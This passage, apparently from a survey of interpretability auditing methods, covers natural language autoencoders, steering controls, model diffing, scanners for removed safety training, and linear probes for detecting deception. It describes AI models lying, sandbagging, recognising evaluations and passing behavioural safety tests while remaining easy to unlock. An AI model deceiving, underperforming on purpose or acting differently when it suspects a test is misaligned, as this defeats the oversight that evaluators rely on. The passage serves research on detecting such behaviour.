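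where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the description and $AR(z)$ is the reconstruction. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\big]}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$. If that error is 1.0 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the FVE is 1 - 0.3/1.0 = 0.7. Guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

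The loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs began to produce garbled text while the FVE went up. The finished recipe uses a warm start and also penalises the verbalizer if its output moves too far from what it produced just after that stage.

### Testing the explanations

Two models that train together could develop a private code, for example by using the order of the passages to carry information that no human reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. If the reconstructor relied on exact wording or order, these changes should have damaged the reconstruction badly, but the FVE fell only slightly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) also found no private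 code in a released NLA.

The FVE fell substantially when the researchers cut the explanations to two or three sentences, or rewrote them to remove contradictions. They expected this, because both changes remove information. But the drop also suggests that contradictory claims help the reconstructor, which is a problem for anyone who wants to read the explanation as a description.

The researchers also compared the explanations with SAE features active on the same text and generally found strong agreement. However, NLA claims are often much more specific than the broad concepts that features usually represent, so the agreement doesn't confirm the claims' details.

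A stronger test is to edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it ended the next line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of that line, the NLA explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference as a steering vector at the line break:

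$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad \Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}})$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. When $\alpha$ was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, including one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

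This could have worked simply because the edited text contained the word "mouse". The researchers' other experiment doesn't have this problem. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a scoring rule that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanations and added the resulting vector at a single token of the prompt. Odd answers became more common, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. Every answer was still a number, so the steering hadn't just broken the model.

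Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as if the prompt had said that even numbers were penalised. They argue that the experiment shows that this internal state affects the choice, but not whether it is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

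The weaker reading seems right, and the same doubt applies to the rhyme experiment. Both experiments test whether the reconstructor can turn text into a useful vector more than whether the verbalizer described the activation correctly. Even if the original explanation had been correct only by chance, the difference between a text about mice and one about rabbits might still push a poem towards mice. Making the same edit to an explanation of an unrelated activation would show how much the result depends on the original explanation being correct.

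### Confabulation

NLA explanations contain many false statements. For example, one explanation described a text about Korean historical records as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text didn't mention. Statements like this, which neither the activation nor its context supports, are called confabulations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim the NLA made about that text. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about specifics. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) gives Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' figures as 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text.

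Claims that recurred were also more likely to be true. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and checked whether claims from the final token had appeared at earlier ones. They now give more weight to recurring claims. This is sensible, but the ten descriptions are not independent evidence. They come from one verbalizer and neighbouring activations in one text, so the same mistake could recur too.

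In principle, the reconstructor could be used to check claims, since a claim unrelated to the activation shouldn't help rebuild it. The researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, removing true claims hurt the reconstruction more than removing false ones. The pattern was too noisy to rely on for individual texts, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any particular claim.

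Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although it should fall if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones do. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three smaller open-weight models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and for each one the input text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. Given a sentence about a singer whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA called him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell in the same passage.

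The 75% figure may overstate how often the explanations were wrong. Lek and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the text neither stated nor implied it, so a correct account of what the model was about to write could count as a confabulation. The explanations also carried information, since another language model that saw only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates more than 96% of the time.

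Zhang and Turner showed that a description can be informative even when its claims are unreliable. They repeated the warm start on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, but told Claude to write only false statements about each text. After reinforcement learning, this NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of a normally trained one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training on reconstruction had barely corrected the false claims. Even in the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

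One likely reason is that the explanations still contained a little truth. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it was supposed to be lying, and the final passage of the explanation, which describes that word, contributes most to reconstruction. An NLA trained on this passage alone reached 0.67. Certain kinds of false claims may also have reliably accompanied certain kinds of text, so the reconstructor could learn the connection.

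(Zhang and Turner had some better news as well. When they had Claude end every summary by demanding the destruction of Carthage, reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps. It gets rid of statements that are the same for every text, because they take up space without helping the reconstructor.)

Šekrst and Geld point out that reconstructing an activation from a text shows that the text identifies the activation, not that it describes it. A number plate identifies a car without describing its engine. Denamganaï tried to measure this gap by using a released NLA's reconstructor as a judge. The reconstructor matched explanations to the right activations in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other activations. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim altered to be false, it chose the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error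 of 6.7 points, that is hard to distinguish from guessing. However, the experiment treats the verbalizer's explanation as true, and there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to choose the original where its claim was already false.

Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that the reconstructor has to make a single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that correctly says "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right still average to zero, as all four directions did. The reconstructor's best guess therefore doesn't improve, and the verbalizer gets no reward for being accurate. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards an explanation for narrowing down the possible activations. On Gemma-3-12B, it reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 77.8% to 60.8%, while the explanations stayed about as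 useful.

All of these error rates are for claims about the text the model was reading, because a judge can check those. An auditor is usually more interested in claims about the model's thinking, such as "the model suspects that this is a test". Nobody has a comparable error rate for these claims, which could be more or less reliable than claims about the text. The advice to trust themes and repeated claims is based entirely on claims about the text, so it may not apply to claims about the model's thinking. Researchers can still check such claims indirectly. For example, Anthropic tested whether the NLA's reports of evaluation awareness changed as expected with the prompt.

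### Comparing the two methods

The main practical difference is that an oracle answers an evaluator's question, while an NLA describes an activation without being given one. An oracle is convenient when the evaluator has something specific to ask, but the question itself can suggest a plausible answer. If an evaluator asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can guess from the question alone. An NLA description that mentions Russian unprompted is better evidence, and it may raise a possibility that nobody would have thought to ask about.

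Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of the question shifted the scores of oracles they had trained by about 10% in either direction. One such rewording replaced "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" On a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently invented an explanation about memorable brand names. They trained the oracles with a minimal recipe and one narrow set of questions, so a better oracle might be more consistent.

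NLAs take considerably more compute than oracles. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 in 90 GPU-hours. The reinforcement learning stage of an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, a model less than half that size, took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours. An NLA also generates around 500 tokens for every activation it explains, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. For longer transcripts, an evaluator has to choose which tokens to explain and may miss the relevant ones.

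An NLA doesn't always need retraining for each new version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned versions of four models, and reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model.

In both methods, the explaining model is a large network that can fill gaps with its own knowledge, and the evaluator can't see which part of an activation led to which statement. A linear probe has much less capacity to add information of its own. Anthropic's researchers mostly use NLAs to come up with hypotheses, which they test with other methods such as steering or a search of the training data. An oracle's answers also need to be tested with other methods.

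## How are behaviour patterns characterised from the inside?

A readout from a probe or an oracle is a claim about what an activation contains. To test whether the model's behaviour depends on that content, researchers change the activation and check whether the output changes, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they swapped "spider" for "ant". Researchers can replace an activation with one from another prompt (patching), remove it (ablation) or shift it in a chosen direction (steering).

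### Patching and ablation

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the France prompt and saves its activations. In the corrupted run, they give it the Italy prompt but overwrite the activation at one layer and one token with the one saved from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation carried the information about the country. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where the model carries that information.

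*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) sets out the usual measure of a patch's effect, which is the change in the difference between the two answers' logits. Suppose the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is 4 in the clean run and -4 in the corrupted run. If patching one activation raises the difference from -4 to 2, it restores 6 of the 8 points, or 75%.

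The same change in logit difference can change the probability by very different amounts. If these were the only two possible answers, moving the logit difference from -4 to -2 would raise the probability of "Paris" from 2% to 12%, while moving it from -1 to 1 would raise it from 27% to 73%. For this reason, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide by Heimersheim and Nanda, recommends including at least one measure like the logit difference.

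The guide also warns that the direction of the patch matters. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) tests whether the clean activations they replace were necessary. Suppose two attention heads both pass on the name of the country, and either would be enough. Denoising either one restores "Paris", but noising either one alone leaves the answer unchanged because the other still works. An auditor who only tried noising might conclude that neither head contributed to the answer.

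In ablation, which doesn't need a second prompt, the researcher replaces an activation with zeros, its average over many texts or its value on an unrelated text, and measures what the model can no longer do. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation, including the inserted value and the tokens it applies to, and finds that earlier work had combined them in many ways. Two teams that ablate the same component can therefore be running quite different experiments.

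Replacing a component's output with zeros is the crudest choice, because the component may never output zeros in normal use. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score answers, cautions users about this. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention, not only zeroing, produce activations unlike any the model would compute by itself. This is sometimes harmless, but the paper also constructs cases in which the unnatural activation switches on a normally dormant pathway and the output still changes as the researcher predicted. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real models, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), which reviews the dispute.

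### Steering and its controls

Steering adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the activations while the model writes. To build a vector for sycophancy, a researcher might take questions in which the user states a wrong opinion and pair an answer that agrees with one that corrects the mistake. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, write the common recipe as

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\big), \qquad v = \frac{\bar d}{\lVert \bar d \rVert}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

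(with slightly different symbols). Here $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the two members of pair $i$, and $\alpha$ is the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes in the opposite direction.

This steering direction is the difference of means that probes use, scaled to a length of 1. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how widely the direction separated the two groups and how strongly the trait appeared in the steered text.

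A change in behaviour doesn't show that the vector represents the intended concept either. Adding a large vector in almost any direction to a model's activations will disrupt the model, which may well make it less sycophantic. The standard control is to add random vectors of the same size and compare the results.

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so Luo and colleagues adjusted each direction's strength until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. They then tested a vector against sycophancy on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. Its average effect was 4.23 logits, and none of 320 random directions matched it. Still, the top 5% of the random directions had effects of 2.35 or more, over half as large, so a steering result is weak evidence that the chosen direction matters unless it is compared with random directions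 of matched strength.

Beating random directions is also a fairly easy test to pass. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular one, so the comparison mostly shows that the vector isn't arbitrary. For a stricter control, Luo and colleagues rebuilt the vector from the same pairs after randomly swapping which member counted as positive. Four of the 320 vectors built this way beat the real one, which failed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

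Even this failure is hard to interpret, because the scrambled vectors used as controls can closely resemble the real one. If every pair differs by exactly (1, 0), random swaps followed by rescaling can only give (1, 0) or (-1, 0), so half of the controls are the real vector. The overlap was less extreme here, but a quarter of the scrambled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), and all four that outperformed it were above 0.8. Luo and colleagues recommend that auditors report these similarities alongside the result.

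Steering experiments must also control for coherence. As $\alpha$ grows, the text becomes repetitive and then breaks down, but a scoring model may still detect the trait in it. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) shows this trade-off on a harmless task, in which generated prose is steered between calm and storm in the style of Joseph Conrad's *Typhoon*. Steering worked best in the middle layers at high strengths, where coherence also suffered. A language model rated Conrad's own passages 4.91 for coherence, while text from the eight settings that the researchers kept averaged 3.5.

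Comparing methods at the same steering strength $\alpha$ is unfair, because one may make the text less coherent than another does. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) instead searches for the strength at which each method's text scores 80 for coherence, and compares how strongly the trait appears in that text.

### A sensitivity audit

Steering can be used to audit a model when there is a rule about how the model should behave. If a lender requires its model to ignore gender, strengthening or weakening the model's representation of gender should not change its decisions. Cyberey and colleagues used this idea in their white-box test of simulated legal, credit, admissions and medical decisions.

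Their vector comes from texts with different amounts of gendered language, and they weight each text by the model's own reaction to it. If the model gives 90% to female words and 10% to male words after a text, that text counts for 0.8, while one that splits them evenly counts for nothing. They first subtract the average activation on neutral texts. (For race, they used sentences in African American Language and White Mainstream English, the two dialects in their datasets.) They then remove explicit mentions of gender from the profile that the model will judge and change its activations by

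$$h' = (h - \rho\,\hat v) + \lambda v, \qquad \rho = (h - \bar h_o)\cdot \hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is the gender direction at length 1 and $\bar h_o$ is the neutral average. Subtracting $\rho\,\hat v$ takes out whatever gender signal remains, so that every profile starts from the same neutral point. The vector $v$ is $\hat v$ rescaled so that strengths from -1 to 1 cover the range of gender signals the model can express. Cyberey and colleagues run each profile at steps of 0.2 across that range and fit a straight line to the outputs. The slope of the line is the model's sensitivity, and the auditor decides how small it must be to pass.

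Here is an invented example with a hiring score. A model outputs the probability that it would recommend an applicant for interview. The applicant's activation is (3, 1), the neutral average is (1, 1) and the gender direction is (1, 0). The applicant is 2 units from neutral along that direction, so the subtraction moves the activation to (1, 1). If $v$ is (2, 0), a strength of 0.5 then moves it to (2, 1). Suppose the scores come out as follows, with positive strengths towards female:

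| Strength λ | -1 | -0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview score (invented) | 66% | 63% | 60% | 59% | 57% |

The best-fitting line has a slope of -4.4, so the applicant loses 4.4 percentage points for each unit of steering towards female. If the auditor allowed a loss of at most 1 point per unit, the model would fail.

In the audit, the results of the two kinds of test differed most clearly in credit scoring, where the models judged 1,000 profiles from a German dataset. Negative numbers below mean the model predicted bad credit more often for men than for women.

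| Model | Changing the stated gender | Strongly gendered first names | Steering (slope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | -0.69 | -4.26 | -5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | -1.16 | -2.94 | -2.36 |
| Finance version of Llama-3 | 1.10 | -1.84 | -3.66 |

A fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed gaps of less than 2 points on every test. For Llama, changing the word "male" to "female" suggested almost no bias, while steering suggested a good deal. A different black-box test, which used names, confirmed the bias. Cyberey and colleagues took the names from American birth records, and the gap of -4.26 comes only from names that nearly always belong to one sex. When they included more ambiguous names, the gap shrank to below 1 point. Ordinary text can therefore produce a bias close to the steering estimate, but most names don't produce one that large.

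The columns use slightly different units. The black-box figures are gaps between two groups, while the slope is the change per unit of steering strength. Strength runs from -1 to 1, a range of two units, so steering from one end to the other would change Llama's output by about 10 points. The numbers are more useful for showing that a dependence exists than for estimating how much bias an applicant would face.

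On the admissions and medical tasks, both methods found little bias for most models, which is some evidence that steering doesn't find bias everywhere. Cyberey and colleagues also checked for side effects by measuring how much of the variation in credit predictions came from each legitimate factor, such as credit history. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07.

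The judicial results are the most striking but the least reliable. When the only evidence was a sentence in one dialect or the other, conviction rates from Saul-7B, a model for legal texts, differed by 2.9 points between the dialects. Steering towards the Black racial concept gave a slope of 19.7, while a second race vector, built from a different dataset and at a different layer, gave a slope of 4.6. Steering raised conviction rates in all four models, but when the prompt explicitly stated the speaker's race, all four convicted Black speakers *less* often than white ones, by 6 to 15 points.

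Cyberey and colleagues emphasise that their two vectors never disagree about the direction of the bias on this task, whereas the black-box tests sometimes do. This consistency is an advantage in a measure, but both vectors could still capture something other than what an explicit statement of race triggers, such as how the model responds to informal speech. The model may also have learned to compensate for bias when race is mentioned but not when it is implied. Distinguishing these explanations would take more tests, including random-vector controls, which the audit doesn't report. For now, the credit result is stronger because a test with ordinary text supports it.

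### Persona vectors

Auditors can also use steering vectors to measure a model's character. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which represent traits such as a tendency to flatter. Their method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, which it uses to automatically generate text that shows the trait and text that doesn't. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets of text (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

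Adding the vector brings out the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait, which may help when fine-tuning has introduced an unwanted one. An evaluator can also monitor the trait without intervening, by computing the dot product of the vector with the model's activations during a conversation and watching whether the score rises. The textbook also describes later work that built ten vectors, two for each of psychology's "Big Five" personality dimensions, and added vectors together to control several traits at once.

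An evaluator can use the same arithmetic to flag a change in character after fine-tuning. They run the same questions through the model before and after, subtract the first average activation from the second, and take the dot product of the difference with the persona vector. As an invented example, if the average activation moves from (1, 2) to (3, 2.5) and the vector for flattery is (0.8, 0.6), the shift towards flattery is 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.9. This takes little compute, and a developer could use it to notice a side effect they had no behavioural test for.

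However, a shift of 1.9 can't be interpreted until someone has measured how much more the model flatters people at that level. The result on 50 behaviours also suggests caution in comparing traits, because a wide separation in activations didn't predict how strongly steering would affect the output. A persona vector used this way is a probe, so it needs the same controls as any other probe.

### What did fine-tuning change?

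With persona vectors, the evaluator has to name a trait first. Model diffing compares two versions of a model without starting from a particular trait, so it can reveal changes nobody expected.

Crosscoders are one tool for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns a single list of features for both versions, with a separate direction for each feature in each version. If a feature's direction vector is close to zero in the original model but not in the fine-tuned one, fine-tuning may have created the feature. An ordinary autoencoder trained on one model can't make this comparison directly. Crosscoders have methodological problems, and researchers have proposed corrections for them.

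Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that something much simpler often works. They ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference between the two activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}\big[h^{\text{tuned}}_j - h^{\text{original}}_j\big]$$

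The text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, so the difference in activations might have been uninformative. The researchers read it with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt of repeated words and records the word the model repeats next. They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as a steering vector.

The results were often easy for anyone to interpret. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers, and its top ten Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Another had learned false facts about baking. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about a method for baking cakes.

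To measure how useful this was, Minder and colleagues gave the readings to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned. The agent could also send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified the broad topic for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no readings. The agent with the readings also earned a high grade on specific details for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the agent without them. Language models graded the answers, but using different graders made little difference.

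The researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every document in a narrow training set is about cakes, the model can reduce its errors by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they took three fine-tuned models and replaced the part of each model's activation along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's value. All three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text, as overfitting would imply. As a control, they patched along differences between the original model's activations at two random tokens, because the rest of the network may hardly use plain random directions. These control patches had effects close to zero in most cases.

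Minder and colleagues acknowledge that, given this explanation, the 91% may reflect unusually easy cases, because the models were narrowly trained. When they mixed ordinary text into the training data, the traces faded quickly. When ordinary text made up half the data, no agent averaged above 2, the grade for identifying the broad topic. Some of the models trained on mixed data also learned the false facts less well, so there was less to find. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

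The objection seems to discredit the method's success rate, but the method is still well worth trying for someone who downloads a model and suspects narrow tampering, because it takes very little compute. A developer can't expect the first five tokens to reveal what months of varied training did to a new model. Many experiments in this field use narrowly trained model organisms, so other detection methods may also look better than they are.

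### Diffing during training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives an example of the harder case. Anthropic's researchers compared an early snapshot from post-training (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) with the finished model. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot, checked that it could also reconstruct other snapshots' activations, and ranked its features by how much their average strength had grown on several sets of prompts.

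Features related to fakery had grown the most on scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. A feature the researchers labelled "fake or suspicious content" grew most on two sets of scenarios, and one for machine-generated text grew most on a set about blackmail. Features hardly changed on ordinary documents, and those that grew on everyday chat questions mostly concerned the format of a conversation. In the clearest case, the researchers measured features on the prompts alone, so the growth couldn't have come from the model writing that it was in a test.

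Some features had also weakened on these scenarios, including one that responds to text from mystical, often harmful AI characters. Anthropic sees this as a hint that the model's alignment had really improved. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed, but says its experiments are far from conclusive and can't rule deception out.

The significance of such a list depends on how its features are named. The top ten also contained features for colons in data files, fragments of words and JavaScript code. An automated system named most of the features, but the researchers labelled the ones about fakery themselves after examining the texts that activated them. Even if all those labels are right, the researchers could have overlooked a feature whose importance wasn't obvious from its name.

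Anthropic's second method, logit diff amplification, compares outputs and needs no feature names. At each token, software exaggerates the difference between the two models:

$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{new}} - \text{logits}_{\text{old}})$$

If a word has a logit of 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one, amplification gives it a logit of 3 at $\alpha = 1$. A tendency that rarely appears in normal use may then appear often. Amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and the earlier Sonnet 4 made the model remark more often, and earlier, that a scenario looked like a test. In one case the amplified model pointed this out when Sonnet 4.5 had not.

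Two quite different methods pointed to the same change. Neither shows that recognising a test made the model behave better, and Anthropic then examined this by steering against the representations involved. The company also suspects that the model could recognise tests from near the start of post-training and that this ability only became more prominent. A feature's growth could reflect either a new ability or greater use of an old one.

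### Has someone altered the safety training?

Someone may have removed an open-weight model's safety training before uploading it, perhaps under its original name. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents AMS, a scanner that looks for this without asking the model to do anything harmful.

AMS runs 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts. A pair on harmful content might ask how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. It takes the difference of means as the direction, scores each prompt along it and computes

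$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu^+ - \mu^-}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average scores of the two groups and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is their typical spread. If the averages are 10 and 2 and the spread is 2, the separation is 4. Dividing by the spread makes the figure easier to compare across models than DeepSight's raw distances. A model passes with a separation above 3.5, and one below 2 counts as having no detectable safety training. The scan takes under a minute.

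Messenger tested AMS on 14 models, including standard chat models, raw models without safety training and versions that other people had altered. Because he had chosen the thresholds using the same models, he repeated the test 14 times, each time setting the thresholds on 13 models and classifying the one left out. AMS classified 10 of the 14 correctly.

He argues that two of the four errors were faults in the labels. A standard Mistral chat model failed the scan, but it also complied with 95% of a set of harmful requests. A Llama model with its refusals removed got a worse rating than its label called for, but it complied with 93%. His argument is reasonable, but rechecking just the errors can only raise the score. The scan clearly missed the other two models, an altered Gemma and an uncensored Llama, which both passed although they complied with nearly every request.

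The separations are also uncertain. When Messenger resampled the 16 pairs, the typical 95% interval was 3.4 wide, and 62% of the intervals included the pass mark of 3.5. One model's separation, 8.37, lay outside its own interval of 3.64 to 7.95. He attributes this to choosing the direction and measuring the separation on the same pairs. The obvious remedy, as with any probe, would be to score the direction on new pairs.

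If the user has a trusted copy of the original model, AMS can also compare its directions with those of the model being tested. To pass, the directions must have a cosine similarity above 0.8, and the separation must change by less than 20%. Messenger reports that this check catches the altered Gemma model, but the result depends on which layers are counted. The similarity fell to 0.70 in some middle layers, but it averaged about 0.84. At the layer where the original model's separation was largest, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation changed by about 15%, so the model would pass on those figures.

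AMS does not detect the uncensored Llama. The model's separation stayed above 4 at every layer Messenger tried, and its direction was largely intact. The model apparently still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones but no longer refuses the harmful ones. Messenger treats this as a limit of scanning activations and recommends combining the scan with behavioural tests, which would have exposed this model at once.

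Behavioural tests can miss large differences in how firmly models refuse harmful requests. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) shows this with models deliberately built to match the refusals of ordinary safety-trained models. A probe on their activations couldn't tell the two kinds apart either. Small targeted changes to the internals made the purpose-built models comply far more readily than the ordinary ones, while random changes of the same size had much less effect. The paper concludes that an auditor has to intervene on a model as well as observe it.

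Jiang and colleagues present this as proof that such models can exist, and they don't claim that ordinary training produces them. The finding matters most for open-weight models, whose users can alter the internals. Someone who can only send prompts to a company's model can't make these changes directly, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that prompts alone would have the same effect.

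## Can a probe tell when a model is deceiving or cheating?

A model that deceives well gives answers that look honest, so evaluators would like to detect deception from its activations. In the best-known attempt, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe. Real examples of a model deceiving someone are hard to collect, so they trained it on substitutes.

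The researchers took true statements such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" and presented each one as the model's own response to two prompts, one telling it to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. The probe learned to tell from the activations which prompt the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe was trained on activations from "The blue whale is the" but not from the rest of the sentence.

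They then tried the probe on much richer scenarios. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an insider tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. Another involves sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, give the probe's AUROC as above 0.96 on datasets like these. That is impressive given that it was trained only on simple facts, though the probe also sometimes flagged completely honest responses.

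### Harder and more varied lies

Natarajan and colleagues built the same kind of probe for a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten deception datasets. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.689. It was 0.984 when the prompt explicitly told the model to lie about itself, but 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on a dataset in which the model is under pressure to contradict facts it has learned.

Some of those datasets come from *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of several kinds of lie that open-weight models tell. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, used four of its test sets. They trained probes on a separate collection of honest and dishonest answers and applied them to Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. These are the AUROCs for logistic regression about two-thirds of the way through the layers:

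| What the model lies about | Probe trained elsewhere | Probe trained on the same test set |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means the probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies, which is far worse than guessing. Kretschmar and colleagues had found 0.12 on the same kind of lie with a different model. Reversing the probe's scores would raise the 0.13 to 0.87 but lower the 0.84 in the top row to 0.16. An evaluator who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect can't tell whether to reverse the scores.

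Neither more complex probes nor SAE features consistently improved the results. The results in the last column suggest that the activations do contain usable information. The probes in that column read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive. However, they could also have succeeded by learning quirks of one dataset.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the wording of the honest and dishonest training prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer. They also wrote prompts for specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Choosing the best of these prompts for each dataset gave an average AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.721 for the best single probe. They conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them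 and train a probe for it. The 0.797 is an optimistic estimate, because they chose the best prompts after seeing the test results, but their experiments on synthetic data suggest that matching the prompt to the kind of deception also helps when that kind is known in advance.

A probe's success across topics is weak evidence that it can detect other kinds of lie. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies shared a template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

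### What the probes had learned

The original training data has this kind of weakness because the same statement appears under both prompts, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer yes-or-no questions as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They first scored eight published probes with each answer under its original prompt. Then they put the true and false answers under the same character's prompt, so that the probes could no longer use the prompt to tell them apart.

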